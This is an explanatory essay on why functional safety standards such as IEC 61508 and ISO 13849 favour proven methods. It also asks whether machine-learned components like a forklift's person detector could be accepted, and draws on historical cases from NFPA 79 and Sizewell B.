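# Why functional safety prefers proven methods, and whether it can accept machine-learned components

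## What is functional safety, and what does it demand of software?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software systems working correctly when needed. Engineers in this field build and check the systems that shut down a chemical reactor when its pressure climbs too far, keep two trains off the same stretch of track, or stop a machine when someone opens its guard. They follow international standards that strongly favour simple, well-understood techniques. A deep-learning component can be good at recognising people in camera images, but its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Whether functional safety can accept such a component depends on what the standards require of ordinary software, and why.

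The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the field's base standard, explains what counts as functional safety using the example of an electric motor that might overheat (IEC, 2004). A sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time counts, because it has to act correctly at the right moment. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but doesn't count, because it only has to be there.

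### Hazards, risks and safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a washing machine's spinning drum, which can injure someone who opens the door while it turns. Risk combines how often such an event happens with how severe its consequences are. Since no machine is free of risk, the standards define safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, and an authority or a company has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

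A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts for cleaning. Hazard analysis establishes that once the cover rises by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. Risk assessment then establishes how dependable this function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it and whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The written requirement states both the action and a grade for its dependability, which here is "SIL2".

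### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the generic standard from which several industries derive their own, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Its current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. For a function needed less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers use the probability that it fails when called on. For a function that is needed more often or works continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

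| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 demands, or 1 per 100 million hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 demands, or 1 per 10 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 demands, or 1 per million hours |
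| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 demands, or 1 per 100,000 hours |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 0.005, or one in 200, which falls in the SIL 2 range. If the dangerous situation arises once a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years, so the function reduces the risk by a factor of 200.

No one may claim that a single safety system has a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ on demand, or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, because IEC considers those figures the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. IEC's draft third edition (2025) keeps both limits. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling relies on it.

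A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or brake. "A SIL 2 camera" is shorthand for a camera suitable for use in a SIL 2 function.

### Why software gets methods instead of a failure rate

IEC 61508 divides all failures into two categories. A random hardware failure results from wear or another form of physical degradation, and it happens at a time that nobody can predict. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, translated the term as "your kit breaks". Although the moment is unpredictable, the rate across many similar parts is fairly steady, so engineers can collect failure records and calculate with them. Take a shutdown valve with one dangerous hidden failure per million hours, which a technician tests once a year. On average a failure lies undiscovered for half the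 test interval, so the probability that the valve fails on demand is roughly the failure rate times half the interval:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 8,760 hours ÷ 2 ≈ 0.004

That is within SIL 2. If it were not, the plant could test the valve more often or install another.

A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, production or operation of the system, and it recurs whenever the same conditions arise. If a controller runs a faulty program, repairing or replacing the hardware will not prevent the failure, and a spare running the same program will fail in the same way. Removing the cause requires changing the design or whatever else contains the mistake. Software has no parts that wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

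Such mistakes are often made before anyone writes code. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. According to the summary in IEC (2022), 44% had their primary cause in the specification, 15% in design and implementation, and 20% in changes made after the system entered service. The exact shares deserve little weight, because 44% of 34 incidents is only about fifteen cases and the study covered control systems as a whole, not software alone. But careful coding cannot fix a specification that leaves out a dangerous situation.

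According to the definitions Ladkin quotes from the standard, a failure rate for mistakes of this kind cannot be calculated accurately, because the events that lead to a systematic failure are hard to predict. A faulty program still fails with some frequency in a given use, since the inputs that trigger the fault turn up at irregular times. But engineers have no way to work out that frequency from the design, as they can for the valve.

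IEC 61508 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". By convention, a developer who has met all the requirements of the standard may still regard the numerical target for the safety function as achieved. IEC bases the requirements for systematic faults on practical experience in industry. For software, these requirements consist largely of development methods. The software part of the standard, IEC (2010), rates each method from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", depending on the dependability required. Engineers therefore calculate the failure rate of the hardware and assume that of the software. They do not measure whether SIL 3 methods produce programs ten times as dependable as SIL 2 methods do.

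In the 1970s, designers concentrated on random hardware failures. As systems grew more complex, they had to pay much more attention to systematic failures, and the IEC gives this as the reason integrity levels exist.

### One requirement, from hazard to assessor

For example, suppose specialists in the design, operation and maintenance of a chemical plant go through it in a workshop, asking at each point what could deviate from normal and what would result. They find that the pressure in a reactor could rise beyond what the vessel can stand. They compare the risk with what the company accepts, subtract the risk reduction that other protection already provides, and assign SIL 2 to an automatic shutdown.

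In Lundteigen's example, the software specification then includes the requirement "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure". Further entries make this requirement precise. The trip must happen within 500 milliseconds. Three transmitters measure the pressure, and the software acts when two of them agree. An invalid signal must put the system into a safe state that the designers defined beforehand.

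The next step is the architecture, in which the pressure readings enter through a safety input module, one named controller runs the shutdown logic, a safety network carries the command, and an output module operates the valve. The detailed design then specifies even the wiring, with transmitter PT-101 connected to channel 5 of a particular input card and valve XV-101 to channel 2 of a particular output card, so the programmer has very little left to decide.

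The choice of programming language is narrow too. The standard recommends languages that let the compiler catch many errors, and it discourages features that are hard to verify, such as recursion (a routine that calls itself) and pointers (variables that hold memory addresses). The manufacturer ABB's manual for one of its safety controllers is stricter and bans loops from safety programs written in one of the permitted languages.

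Testing then goes back up through the same stages, which is why engineers draw the process as a V. They test each module against its design, then the modules together, then the complete system. In the last step, validation, they return to the original sentence, raise the pressure signal, and check that the valve closes in time.

Finally, an assessor independent of the project judges whether the team has done all this properly. How independent the assessor must be depends on the SIL. For SIL 2 the standard calls for a separate person or a separate department, depending on the circumstances, and for SIL 4 a separate organisation. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a British guide for assessors, lists the evidence to check for each requirement in the software part of the standard. On a process plant, one or two assessors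 prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and spot-check the main documents. This only works if the documents are linked, so that an assessor who picks out the high-pressure trip can follow it down to channel 5 and back up to a test record.

### The sector standards

Most industries have their own functional safety standards. Road vehicles have ISO 26262, European railways have EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, and the process industry has IEC 61511. Machinery builders can choose between IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. These standards either derive from IEC 61508 or follow similar principles. Aviation software uses DO-178C, which developed separately but also sets stricter requirements as the consequences of failure get worse.

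### Learned components and the forklift

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A full description of one has to cover three things. The training data are the examples, such as several hundred thousand warehouse photographs in which annotators have marked every person. The training procedure is the program that adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the output matches those marks as closely as possible. The frozen model consists of the final weights, which do not change in use, and the code that applies them to new images.

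An engineer can read the training program and look through the photographs, but the weights are harder to review because there may be millions of them and none corresponds to a sentence in a specification. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), points out that conventional development works from the top down, whereas training relies on the quality and completeness of the data, and the result inherits the data's imperfections.

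Freezing a model affects how its failures are classified. Apart from small rounding differences between processors, a frozen model always gives the same answer for the same image. If it overlooks a person crouching behind a pallet, it will overlook that person again in the same image, and only changing the model or another part of the system will correct this. This is a systematic failure as IEC 61508 defines the term, even though nothing has broken and perhaps no one could identify the mistake.

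Consider a driverless forklift in a warehouse. A camera watches the path ahead, a learned detector reports any person in it, and the controller brakes. All the numbers here are invented. The safety function is to stop before the truck reaches the person, and the risk assessment has put it at SIL 2. People get in the truck's way ten times an hour, so the high-demand column of the table applies, and the function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. In a million hours the truck meets ten million people:

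1 failure per 1,000,000 hours ÷ 10 encounters per hour = 1 miss in 10,000,000 encounters

A detector that misses one encounter in 1,000 succeeds 99.9% of the time, but its miss rate is still 10,000 times too high. The truck would fail to detect someone every 100 hours, or about every two and a half weeks in a warehouse that works a single shift.

An encounter here means one person's whole approach, not a single camera frame. If the detector loses someone in one frame but finds them in the next, with time left to brake, it has not missed the encounter. The calculation also gives the detector the entire allowance, but the brakes and the controller need a share, so the real target would be somewhat stricter. Many of the people the detector missed would step aside in time, but the risk assessment that led to SIL 2 already includes this, so it may not be counted again.

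## Why does safety engineering prefer well-understood methods?

The development methods that IEC 61508 favours are mostly old, and many of them restrict what a designer may do. Safety engineers have several arguments for this conservatism. These arguments depend on different facts, so one may apply to a new technology even if another does not.

### Dangerous failures are too rare to learn from

If a shop's new payment page fails for one customer in a thousand, the shop finds out the same day. A safety function gives its owners much less to go on. Take a reactor shutdown with an intended failure probability of 0.005 and one demand a year. Suppose its designers were badly wrong, and it really fails on one demand in 20. The chance of ten years without a failure is then:

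0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the designers were right, the chance of a clean decade is 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95. A clean decade is likely either way, so it does little to help the plant manager tell a good function from one ten times worse.

Because rare failures are hard to observe, engineers pool their experience. A method that thousands of plants have used for thirty years has had many chances to fail, and people have recorded some of its failures. A new method has no such record. But rare failures are just as hard to observe in old methods, and the pooled record is useful only if plants report their failures and use the method under similar conditions.

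The argument is also weaker for a function that acts often. The forklift's detector misses once in 1,000 encounters, so the problem would become apparent within weeks, though it might do so through an injury to a worker.

### Engineers know how familiar parts break

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet operates. Engineers know that too much current can weld its contacts together, so that a machine keeps running after someone presses stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft of the next edition of ISO 13849-2, tells designers to use relays well below their limits, with less than half the rated current through the contacts and no more than 10% of the switching operations they could electrically endure. A relay that could endure a million operations therefore leaves service after 100,000, or after four years on a machine that switches it 100 times a day, 250 days a year.

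A designer who knows how a part fails can also arrange for it to fail safely. If a fuel valve needs power to stay open and a spring closes it when the power is lost, a broken wire shuts off the fuel. The ISO draft lists this approach among its "well-tried safety principles".

Until programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, plants built their shutdown logic from relays. According to Lundteigen, many automation and safety professionals objected that software faults could stay hidden for long periods until an unusual operating condition triggered them. They also worried that software was so easy to change that an update might introduce new faults. Engineers couldn't design around the controllers' failures because they didn't know what those failures would look like, even if the controllers failed no more often than relays.

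However, experience with a component can stop applying when its manufacturing process changes, even if the component looks the same. When electronics manufacturers switched to lead-free processes, old parts could fail in a new way, because pure tin finishes can grow needles, called tin whiskers, that are several hundred micrometres long and can connect two contacts. Designers normally assume that certain resistors will never short-circuit, and leave that fault out of their analysis. According to the ISO draft, this assumption is useless where the risk of whiskers is high.

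### A simple design can be checked completely

The logic in the reactor's pressure trip must act when at least two of the three transmitters read high. Each transmitter reads either high or normal, so there are eight combinations, and the reactor should trip in four of them. An engineer can list all eight and test every one in a few minutes.

Suppose the logic depends on 60 such yes-or-no values, counting inputs and whatever the program has stored from earlier. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. At a million tests per second, checking them all would take more than 36,000 years. Mathematical methods can cover many combinations at once, but they also work best on programs with few parts and clear boundaries between them.

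Lundteigen says the restrictions in IEC 61508 are meant to keep a safety function simple enough for people to verify fully. The standard also gives developers a reason to keep safety software small. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors explains that if one program contains both safety and non-safety functions, the developer must treat all of it as safety software unless the design shows that the two are adequately independent. For example, a manufacturer that mixes shutdown logic with code for drawing graphs must develop the graphing code to the same SIL as the shutdown logic.

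But the simplest design isn't always the safest. Consider again the valve with one dangerous hidden failure per million hours, for which a yearly test gave a failure probability of about 0.004. Suppose a programmable controller can run a daily test that finds 90% of those failures. The failures it finds stay hidden for 12 hours on average, and the rest for half a year:

10⁻⁶ × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 4,380) ≈ 0.00045

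The added complexity has made the valve function almost ten times more dependable, provided that the controller's own faults don't cancel the gain. According to Lundteigen, better diagnosis was one of the benefits that drew industry to programmable controllers despite industry's doubts about them. The ISO draft also calls for a balance between complexity that improves control and simplification that improves reliability.

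### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection have different costs

An assessor who accepts a dangerous system may cause a death. If she rejects a safe one, the company loses money or has to wait. If the first mistake is much worse, she should want strong evidence before accepting any system.

How strong depends on the ratio of the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *A* the cost of wrongly accepting it and *R* the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting is the better choice when

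*p* × *A* < (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* < *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

If wrongly accepting a system is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the assessor should accept only when she is more than 99% sure that the system is safe. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%.

This formula sets the same level of confidence for old and new methods. Old methods usually reach it with less work because much of the evidence already exists, but a new method with equally good evidence would pass just as easily.

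The argument also depends on *R* being small. When the rejected system would have replaced something more dangerous, rejecting it also leads to deaths. The most serious objection to conservatism concerns this harm from delay.

### People get blamed for departing from accepted practice

If a team follows the standard and an accident happens anyway, its members can show that they did what their profession expected. If they used an unusual method, they have to defend the choice on their own, and it will look worse in hindsight. An assessor's incentives are even more lopsided, because she gets little credit if a new method she approved works well and much of the blame if it doesn't.

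This explains how people behave, but it isn't evidence that the accepted method is safer. An engineer who expects to answer for a decision will probably think about it harder, but the same expectation can keep a worse method in use simply because everyone else uses it. When an assessor rejects a new technique, it is therefore worth asking whether she has found a gap in the evidence or just doesn't want to be the first to approve it.

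### What a developer must do to depart from the technique tables

IEC 61508 grades development methods in tables. "HR" means highly recommended, "R" recommended, and "NR" positively not recommended, while a dash means there is no recommendation for or against the method. The following examples come from IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's first edition. IEC revised the tables in 2010, so some current grades may differ.

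| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured programming | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Limited use of recursion | – | R | HR | HR |
| Limited use of pointers | – | R | HR | HR |
| Testing the complete system again after a change | – | R | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

Structured programming means building a program from a few standard patterns, so that a reader can follow the order of its steps. A formal proof shows mathematically that the program does what its specification requires. Dynamic reconfiguration means that a system rearranges itself while running, for example to work around a broken part. This could keep a function working, but the system may then have to stop the machine in an arrangement the engineers didn't test.

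The grades leave developers some choice. Where the table marks several methods with the same number but different letters, one of them is enough. The 1997 draft also warns readers not to assume that a technique missing from the tables is excluded. The 61508 Association says that developers may use alternative techniques that meet the spirit of the standard, but the assessor must then make sure that these techniques are suitable for the requirement and the SIL.

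*Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended* (2025), guidance from the automation equipment maker Omron, states that a developer who leaves out a highly recommended method, or uses one that the standard advises against, should write down the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

A programmer working on a SIL 3 program may want to search a branching list of equipment with a routine that calls itself at each branch. Without a limit on these calls, the program can run out of memory and stop. To defend the choice, she could show that the list never has more than six levels, calculate the memory that six calls need, and add a check that refuses a seventh. She would also need the assessor's agreement early, because rewriting the program later would be expensive. A colleague who uses a plain loop still has to document and sometimes justify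 his methods, but he can cite the table for most of it.

The 2010 edition also has a scale for how convincingly a method achieves its purpose. According to the 61508 Association's guide, the lowest level, R1, covers methods with few or no objective criteria for success, such as tests an engineer picked by judgement. R2 requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests exercised. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the desired property holds, such as a formal proof. The standard informally suggests R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available level for SIL 4.

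This scale lets the inventor of a new method justify it by what it achieves instead of how long people have used it. But she has to make the whole argument herself, whereas the table already records a committee's judgement of the older methods.

### "Well-tried" components in machinery

ISO 13849 makes the preference explicit by classing some parts as "well-tried". The ISO draft's list for electrical systems includes fuses, circuit-breakers, emergency stop devices, transformers, and switches whose mechanism forces the contacts apart. Some parts qualify only under certain conditions. A relay, for example, must be protected against contact welding, and influences such as vibration must be taken into account.

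The conditions for a temperature switch come closest to a general definition. The switch must have a simple and robust design, and its behaviour must be well defined and completely predictable under all conditions. Any electronics it contains must play no part in the safety function. It must also either have a documented record of wide and successful use in similar applications, or have been built and checked according to principles that demonstrate its reliability. A new part can therefore qualify without a long history, as long as its behaviour is completely predictable.

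According to a note in the draft, complex electronics such as programmable controllers, microprocessors and custom chips "cannot be considered equivalent" to well-tried components. Many safety controllers in factories nevertheless contain microprocessors, and they qualify on different grounds. ISO 13849 sorts control systems into categories by their structure. Category 1 relies on well-tried components, while Categories 2 to 4 add checks or a second channel so that a single fault is detected or doesn't disable the function. The builder of a programmable controller has to provide this extra structure and follow the software requirements in ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508.

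If both channels are on the same chip, one fault might disable both the function and its check, because designers can't rule out faults that make an integrated circuit malfunction. According to the draft, it is therefore "highly unlikely" that a single chip could provide the necessary fault tolerance, unless it meets special design rules in IEC 61508.

ISO bases its lists on experience and on consensus among the people who write safety standards. A designer may adapt them to a particular machine, but must justify and document every deviation. If a designer can't technically apply a well-tried principle, they may substitute another measure with the same effect, but not a merely basic principle. Well-tried status isn't permanent or universal, since a part that suits one application may be wrong for another.

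### Three ways to accept a risk on European railways

The European Union's (2013) regulation on significant changes to railways is the clearest legal example of how novelty changes the burden of proof. In the 2013 version, which the Union amended in 2015, the company proposing the change (the proposer) can use any of three principles to show that a risk is acceptable.

The glossary entry in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Code of practice* defines a code of practice as a written set of rules that can control specific hazards if applied correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard, and it must either be widely recognised in the railway sector or be justified by the proposer to the assessment body. If a suitable code covers a hazard, the law treats the risk as acceptable and the proposer need not analyse it further.

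The proposer can compare the new system with a **reference system**, a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe in use. The reference system must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

**Explicit risk estimation** applies when neither of the other principles covers a hazard. The proposer must estimate the risk, in numbers or in words, and compare it with legal criteria. The method must correctly reflect the system in all its modes of operation. The result must also be stable enough that a minor change in an assumption doesn't significantly change the safety requirements.

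Suppose a railway wants to replace the controller of a level crossing. If it buys the model that a neighbouring line has used for years under similar traffic, it can treat the neighbour's crossing as the reference system. If it wants a new kind of sensor to check whether a car is stuck on the tracks, there may be no code of practice or similar system to rely on. The railway then has to estimate how often the sensor will miss a car. If it can only narrow the estimate to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, the requirement for stable results is hard to meet.

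The regulation doesn't forbid the sensor, and it bars the assessment body from imposing any of the three principles on the proposer. But a proposer who covers every hazard with codes of practice can skip most of the analysis and only has to identify the hazards, keep records and undergo an independent assessment. A proposer who departs from a code must show that the alternative is at least as safe.

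Past acceptance also helps later projects. Once an assessment body has reported on a system under this regulation, another body assessing the same system may not reopen that report. This applies only if the system will work under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the assessors applied equivalent criteria for accepting risk. The first railway to adopt a new sensor therefore pays for evidence that the next may get for free, so each has a reason to let another go first.

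### Established good practice in British law

British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974), and has no list of approved components. Engineers usually express this duty as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble that a precaution would take, and may omit the precaution only if those are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

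Few employers do this calculation from scratch, because they normally start from established good practice. The Health and Safety Executive's *Discipline guidance* tells assessors of major hazard sites to compare the measures on site with BS IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, "or equivalent standard". The equivalent may be the company's own standard, which may draw on IEC 61511, IEC 61508 or another recognised international standard. A company that uses recognised practice therefore starts with a comparison its assessor already understands.

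A company with a novel design has to explain why its measures are good enough, but IEC 61508 sets no value for tolerable risk, so the company's management must choose one. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Senior Management Hymn sheet* (2017), a briefing for company leaders, lists this as a "surprising fact". Its example is a risk of death below one in 10,000 per year for each employee, and the Chemical Industries Association recommends that its members do better than that. Meeting the chosen target still doesn't settle whether one more precaution would have been reasonable.

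In a criminal case, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This applies to both conventional and novel designs, but an employer with a conventional design has a ready-made answer.

ALARP can also work against conservatism. If a new technology would clearly reduce the risk at a reasonable price, an employer who refuses it may have trouble proving that nothing more was practicable. Good practice changes as other companies adopt better measures. But it is hard for the innovator to produce evidence that the new technology reduces the risk.

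### Is there evidence that the recommended methods work?

The evidence is thinner than the technique tables suggest. IEC's 1997 draft said that no algorithm could determine the right combination of techniques for a given application. Omron warns that the tables for software "are not checklists" that can guarantee safety integrity, because much depends on the developers' competence and the size and complexity of the job. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the informal scale of rigour accepts methods with no objective criteria for success.

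Graydon and Holloway (2015), two researchers at NASA, argued in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether software safety standards work. Relying on a standard without knowing this is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects data on the results.

Some of the methods are also outdated. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) object that most of the design techniques in the standard's overview date from the twentieth century, and that later versions have replaced or substantially revised all the formal methods it names. The slides give 2002 as the year of the last revision, overlooking the 2010 edition, so they are not fully reliable. They describe the material on coding, software reuse, architecture and testing as still quite relevant.

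Defenders of the tables can reasonably reply that the reason many of the methods help is plain without a large study. A program without recursion can't run out of memory through endless recursion. If a compiler rejects a command that confuses metres with seconds, that mistake never reaches the machine. We can believe that such rules prevent some accidents without comparing a thousand projects, although we would need something like that comparison to learn how many.

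Defenders of the old methods can also point out that weak evidence for those methods isn't evidence for new ones. An inventor who objects that the old methods are unproven too has a point about fairness, but she hasn't shown that her own system is safe.

The safety record of industries that use these standards is harder to interpret. A chemical plant also has relief valves, trained operators and regular maintenance, and its shutdown logic may be very simple. If few people die there, the programming methods account for an unknown share of that safety. Following the tables is therefore decent evidence that a team has avoided well-known mistakes, but poor evidence for any particular failure rate. No one has shown that the recommended methods achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for software, and a regulator should remember this when rejecting a new method because it can't demonstrate that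 rate.

### What does waiting cost?

The best-known attempt to estimate the harm done by excessive caution concerns automated cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the American research organisation RAND, examines how much safer than human drivers these cars should be before a country allows them on the road. It compares a permissive policy, which allows the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

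Nobody knew how quickly people would buy the cars or how fast the technology would improve, so Kalra and Groves ran the comparison for 500 possible futures. Under the permissive policy, the cars arrived in 2020 and kept improving. In the short term, this policy saved more lives in most of the futures. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any future, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

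The dates have passed, and the figures were never a forecast. An example with invented numbers shows what the result depends on. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a country that can replace every car at once. Cars that are 10% safer are available today, and cars that are 90% safer will arrive in ten years.

If the country accepts the first cars now, it saves 100 lives a year, or 1,000 over the ten years. If it can then upgrade to the better version, a country that waited never makes up for those lives. But the country may keep the first version, perhaps because manufacturers have little reason to improve a product that regulators already accept. It would then still save 100 lives a year from year ten, while a country that waited would save 900 and catch up after 1,000 ÷ 800 years, or 15 months. The case for early acceptance depends heavily on continued improvement after approval.

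It also depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer, which the model assumes but which is very difficult to establish in practice. If the cars are 10% more dangerous, the same policy causes 100 extra deaths a year. An assessor who says "not yet" may doubt the measurement, and the RAND comparison can't be used to determine whether she is right.

Other critics object to judging safety by an average. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argued that fewer deaths overall aren't enough, because a car might protect its passengers better but hit more pedestrians, moving the risk onto people who never chose to ride in it. He also held that a good average doesn't excuse a company for releasing a car that drives negligently where a careful human would have coped.

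Kalra and Groves themselves recognised that people may tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from human drivers. A hasty introduction could delay the technology's benefits if an early accident turns the public against it. This effect is hard to model, and regulators could use it to justify almost any delay, so claims that it will occur need evidence in each case.

The consequences of rejecting a good system depend heavily on what people use in the meantime. Rejecting a good automated car does great harm because it leaves the driving to humans, who kill people every day. A driverless forklift may be different. If the warehouse can use a laser scanner with an accepted safety record, or fence people out of the aisles, then rejecting the learned detector only makes the work more expensive and less convenient. But if the alternative is a tired driver who can't see past his load, someone may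 be seriously injured as a result.

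## How did earlier doubtful technologies gain acceptance?

Safety engineers have several times accepted a technology they once refused. Programmable controllers were barred from the emergency stops of American machines for decades before they were allowed. The builders of a British nuclear station had to persuade a regulator that a computer could be trusted to shut down a reactor. Aviation authorities had doubts about object-oriented programming and later about multi-core processors. Each technology faced a specific objection, and its supporters had to accept conditions before they could use it.

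### Programmable controllers in emergency stops

NFPA 79, the American electrical standard for industrial machinery, did not allow software in the most drastic kind of emergency stop until 2002. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) adopted it in 1962, originally for machine tools, and has revised it every few years since.

NFPA (1997) describes three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power at once and lets the machine coast to rest. A Category 1 stop uses the power to brake the machine and then cuts it. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, so designers could not use it for emergencies. A Category 0 emergency stop had to consist entirely of hardwired electromechanical parts and could not depend on electronic logic or a communications network. In a Category 1 emergency stop, electronics could manage the braking, but electromechanical parts had to cut the power at the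 end.

Feeley (2012), in *Machine Safety*, reported that J.B. Titus, who represented Siemens on the NFPA 79 committee, traced the exclusion to the 1970s, when programmable controllers first arrived in factories and engineers thought them too unreliable for safety work. Christopher (2006), in *Machine Safety Update*, gave two reasons already familiar from the process industry: failures were hard to predict without sophisticated self-monitoring, and programs had weak protection against changes.

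Manufacturers responded with controllers designed for safety. According to Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003), an article in an American trade magazine, the logic circuits of such a controller contain several test points, a typical output has more than one device that can interrupt the current, and the power supply fails in a predictable way. Machinery builders could also look at the experience of the process industry, where plants had been using electronic safety systems for years by then, according to Control Design's *There’s safety in machines* (2007).

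The 2002 edition kept the hardwired rule for Category 0 emergency stops but added an exception for electronic systems, and Christopher reprinted its conditions. After any single failure, the system had to shut down in a safe state, stay off until someone had corrected the fault, and not start unexpectedly afterward. It had to give people the same protection as hardwired controls. Its design had to follow an approved standard, and an annex referred readers to IEC 61508. The controller also had to be "listed" for the purpose, which normally means that a testing laboratory has evaluated it. Electromechanical parts still had to perform the final step of removing power.

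The committee stopped requiring one technology and instead specified how any technology must behave. The manufacturers accepted outside evaluation and kept a physical contact for the last step. This took about thirty years from the controllers' arrival in factories. A year after the new edition, Control Design found no surge in use, because American customers still specified hardwired safety circuits. One engineering manager preferred relays because nobody could change them from outside, whereas a program was easier to modify without authorisation.

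The old rule also had drawbacks. Control Design gave the example of a machine with 20 emergency stops wired in series, where a tripped guard stops everything and finding the cause can take a while. These trade articles are good evidence of what persuaded the committee, but they are poor evidence that machines became safer, because they quote many people who sold or installed the equipment and none of them compares accident rates before and after 2002.

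### The computer that protects Sizewell B

The designers of Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station, wanted a computer to decide when to shut the reactor down. A member of Parliament asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers for this. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates, the minister replied that the station would not rely solely on them. The computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a second system without computers would also protect against the "less unlikely" ones.

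The objection concerned mistakes that redundancy can't remove. The primary system has four channels, and any two can trigger a shutdown. *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* (Wilson) shows them as four "guardlines" feeding a vote. If the electronics in one channel break, three remain. But if the channels run the same faulty program, they can all fail to respond to the same dangerous reading. Such failures, in which one cause defeats several channels together, are called common-mode failures. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) found that these failures, rather than the calculated rate of random breakdowns, limited the reliability that could be claimed.

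Accounts of the licensing usually put the accepted claim for the primary system at one failure in 1,000 demands, after an initial target of one in 10,000. The second system made the weaker claim tolerable. An example with invented numbers shows why it only had to cover the more frequent faults. Suppose one kind of fault occurs every ten years, and each protection system fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in

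10 years × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10 million years

Another kind of fault occurs only once in 10,000 years. The primary system alone would fail to respond to it once in 10,000 × 1,000 years, which is also 10 million. A second system would add protection against this rare fault, but the designers would need it much less. The first calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently, and the best support for that assumption is a second system that works on a different principle and contains no software.

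The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, also demanded evidence about the software itself. According to the government's answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* (1991), the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate published its requirements for the software.

Westinghouse supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric reviewed it extensively. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of this work, static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that turns a program into a mathematical model that they can compare with a statement of what the program should do. The analysis was retrospective because the programmers had not written the software with it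 in mind. Two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, worked on how to show that the memory chips in the reactor's computers held the same program that the analysts had read. Engineers also tested the finished system with simulated plant faults.

Nuclear Electric gained acceptance for its computer, but with a weaker reliability claim, a second protection system and extensive checking that it might otherwise have avoided. Both systems were still being designed in 1989, and the station began generating in 1995.

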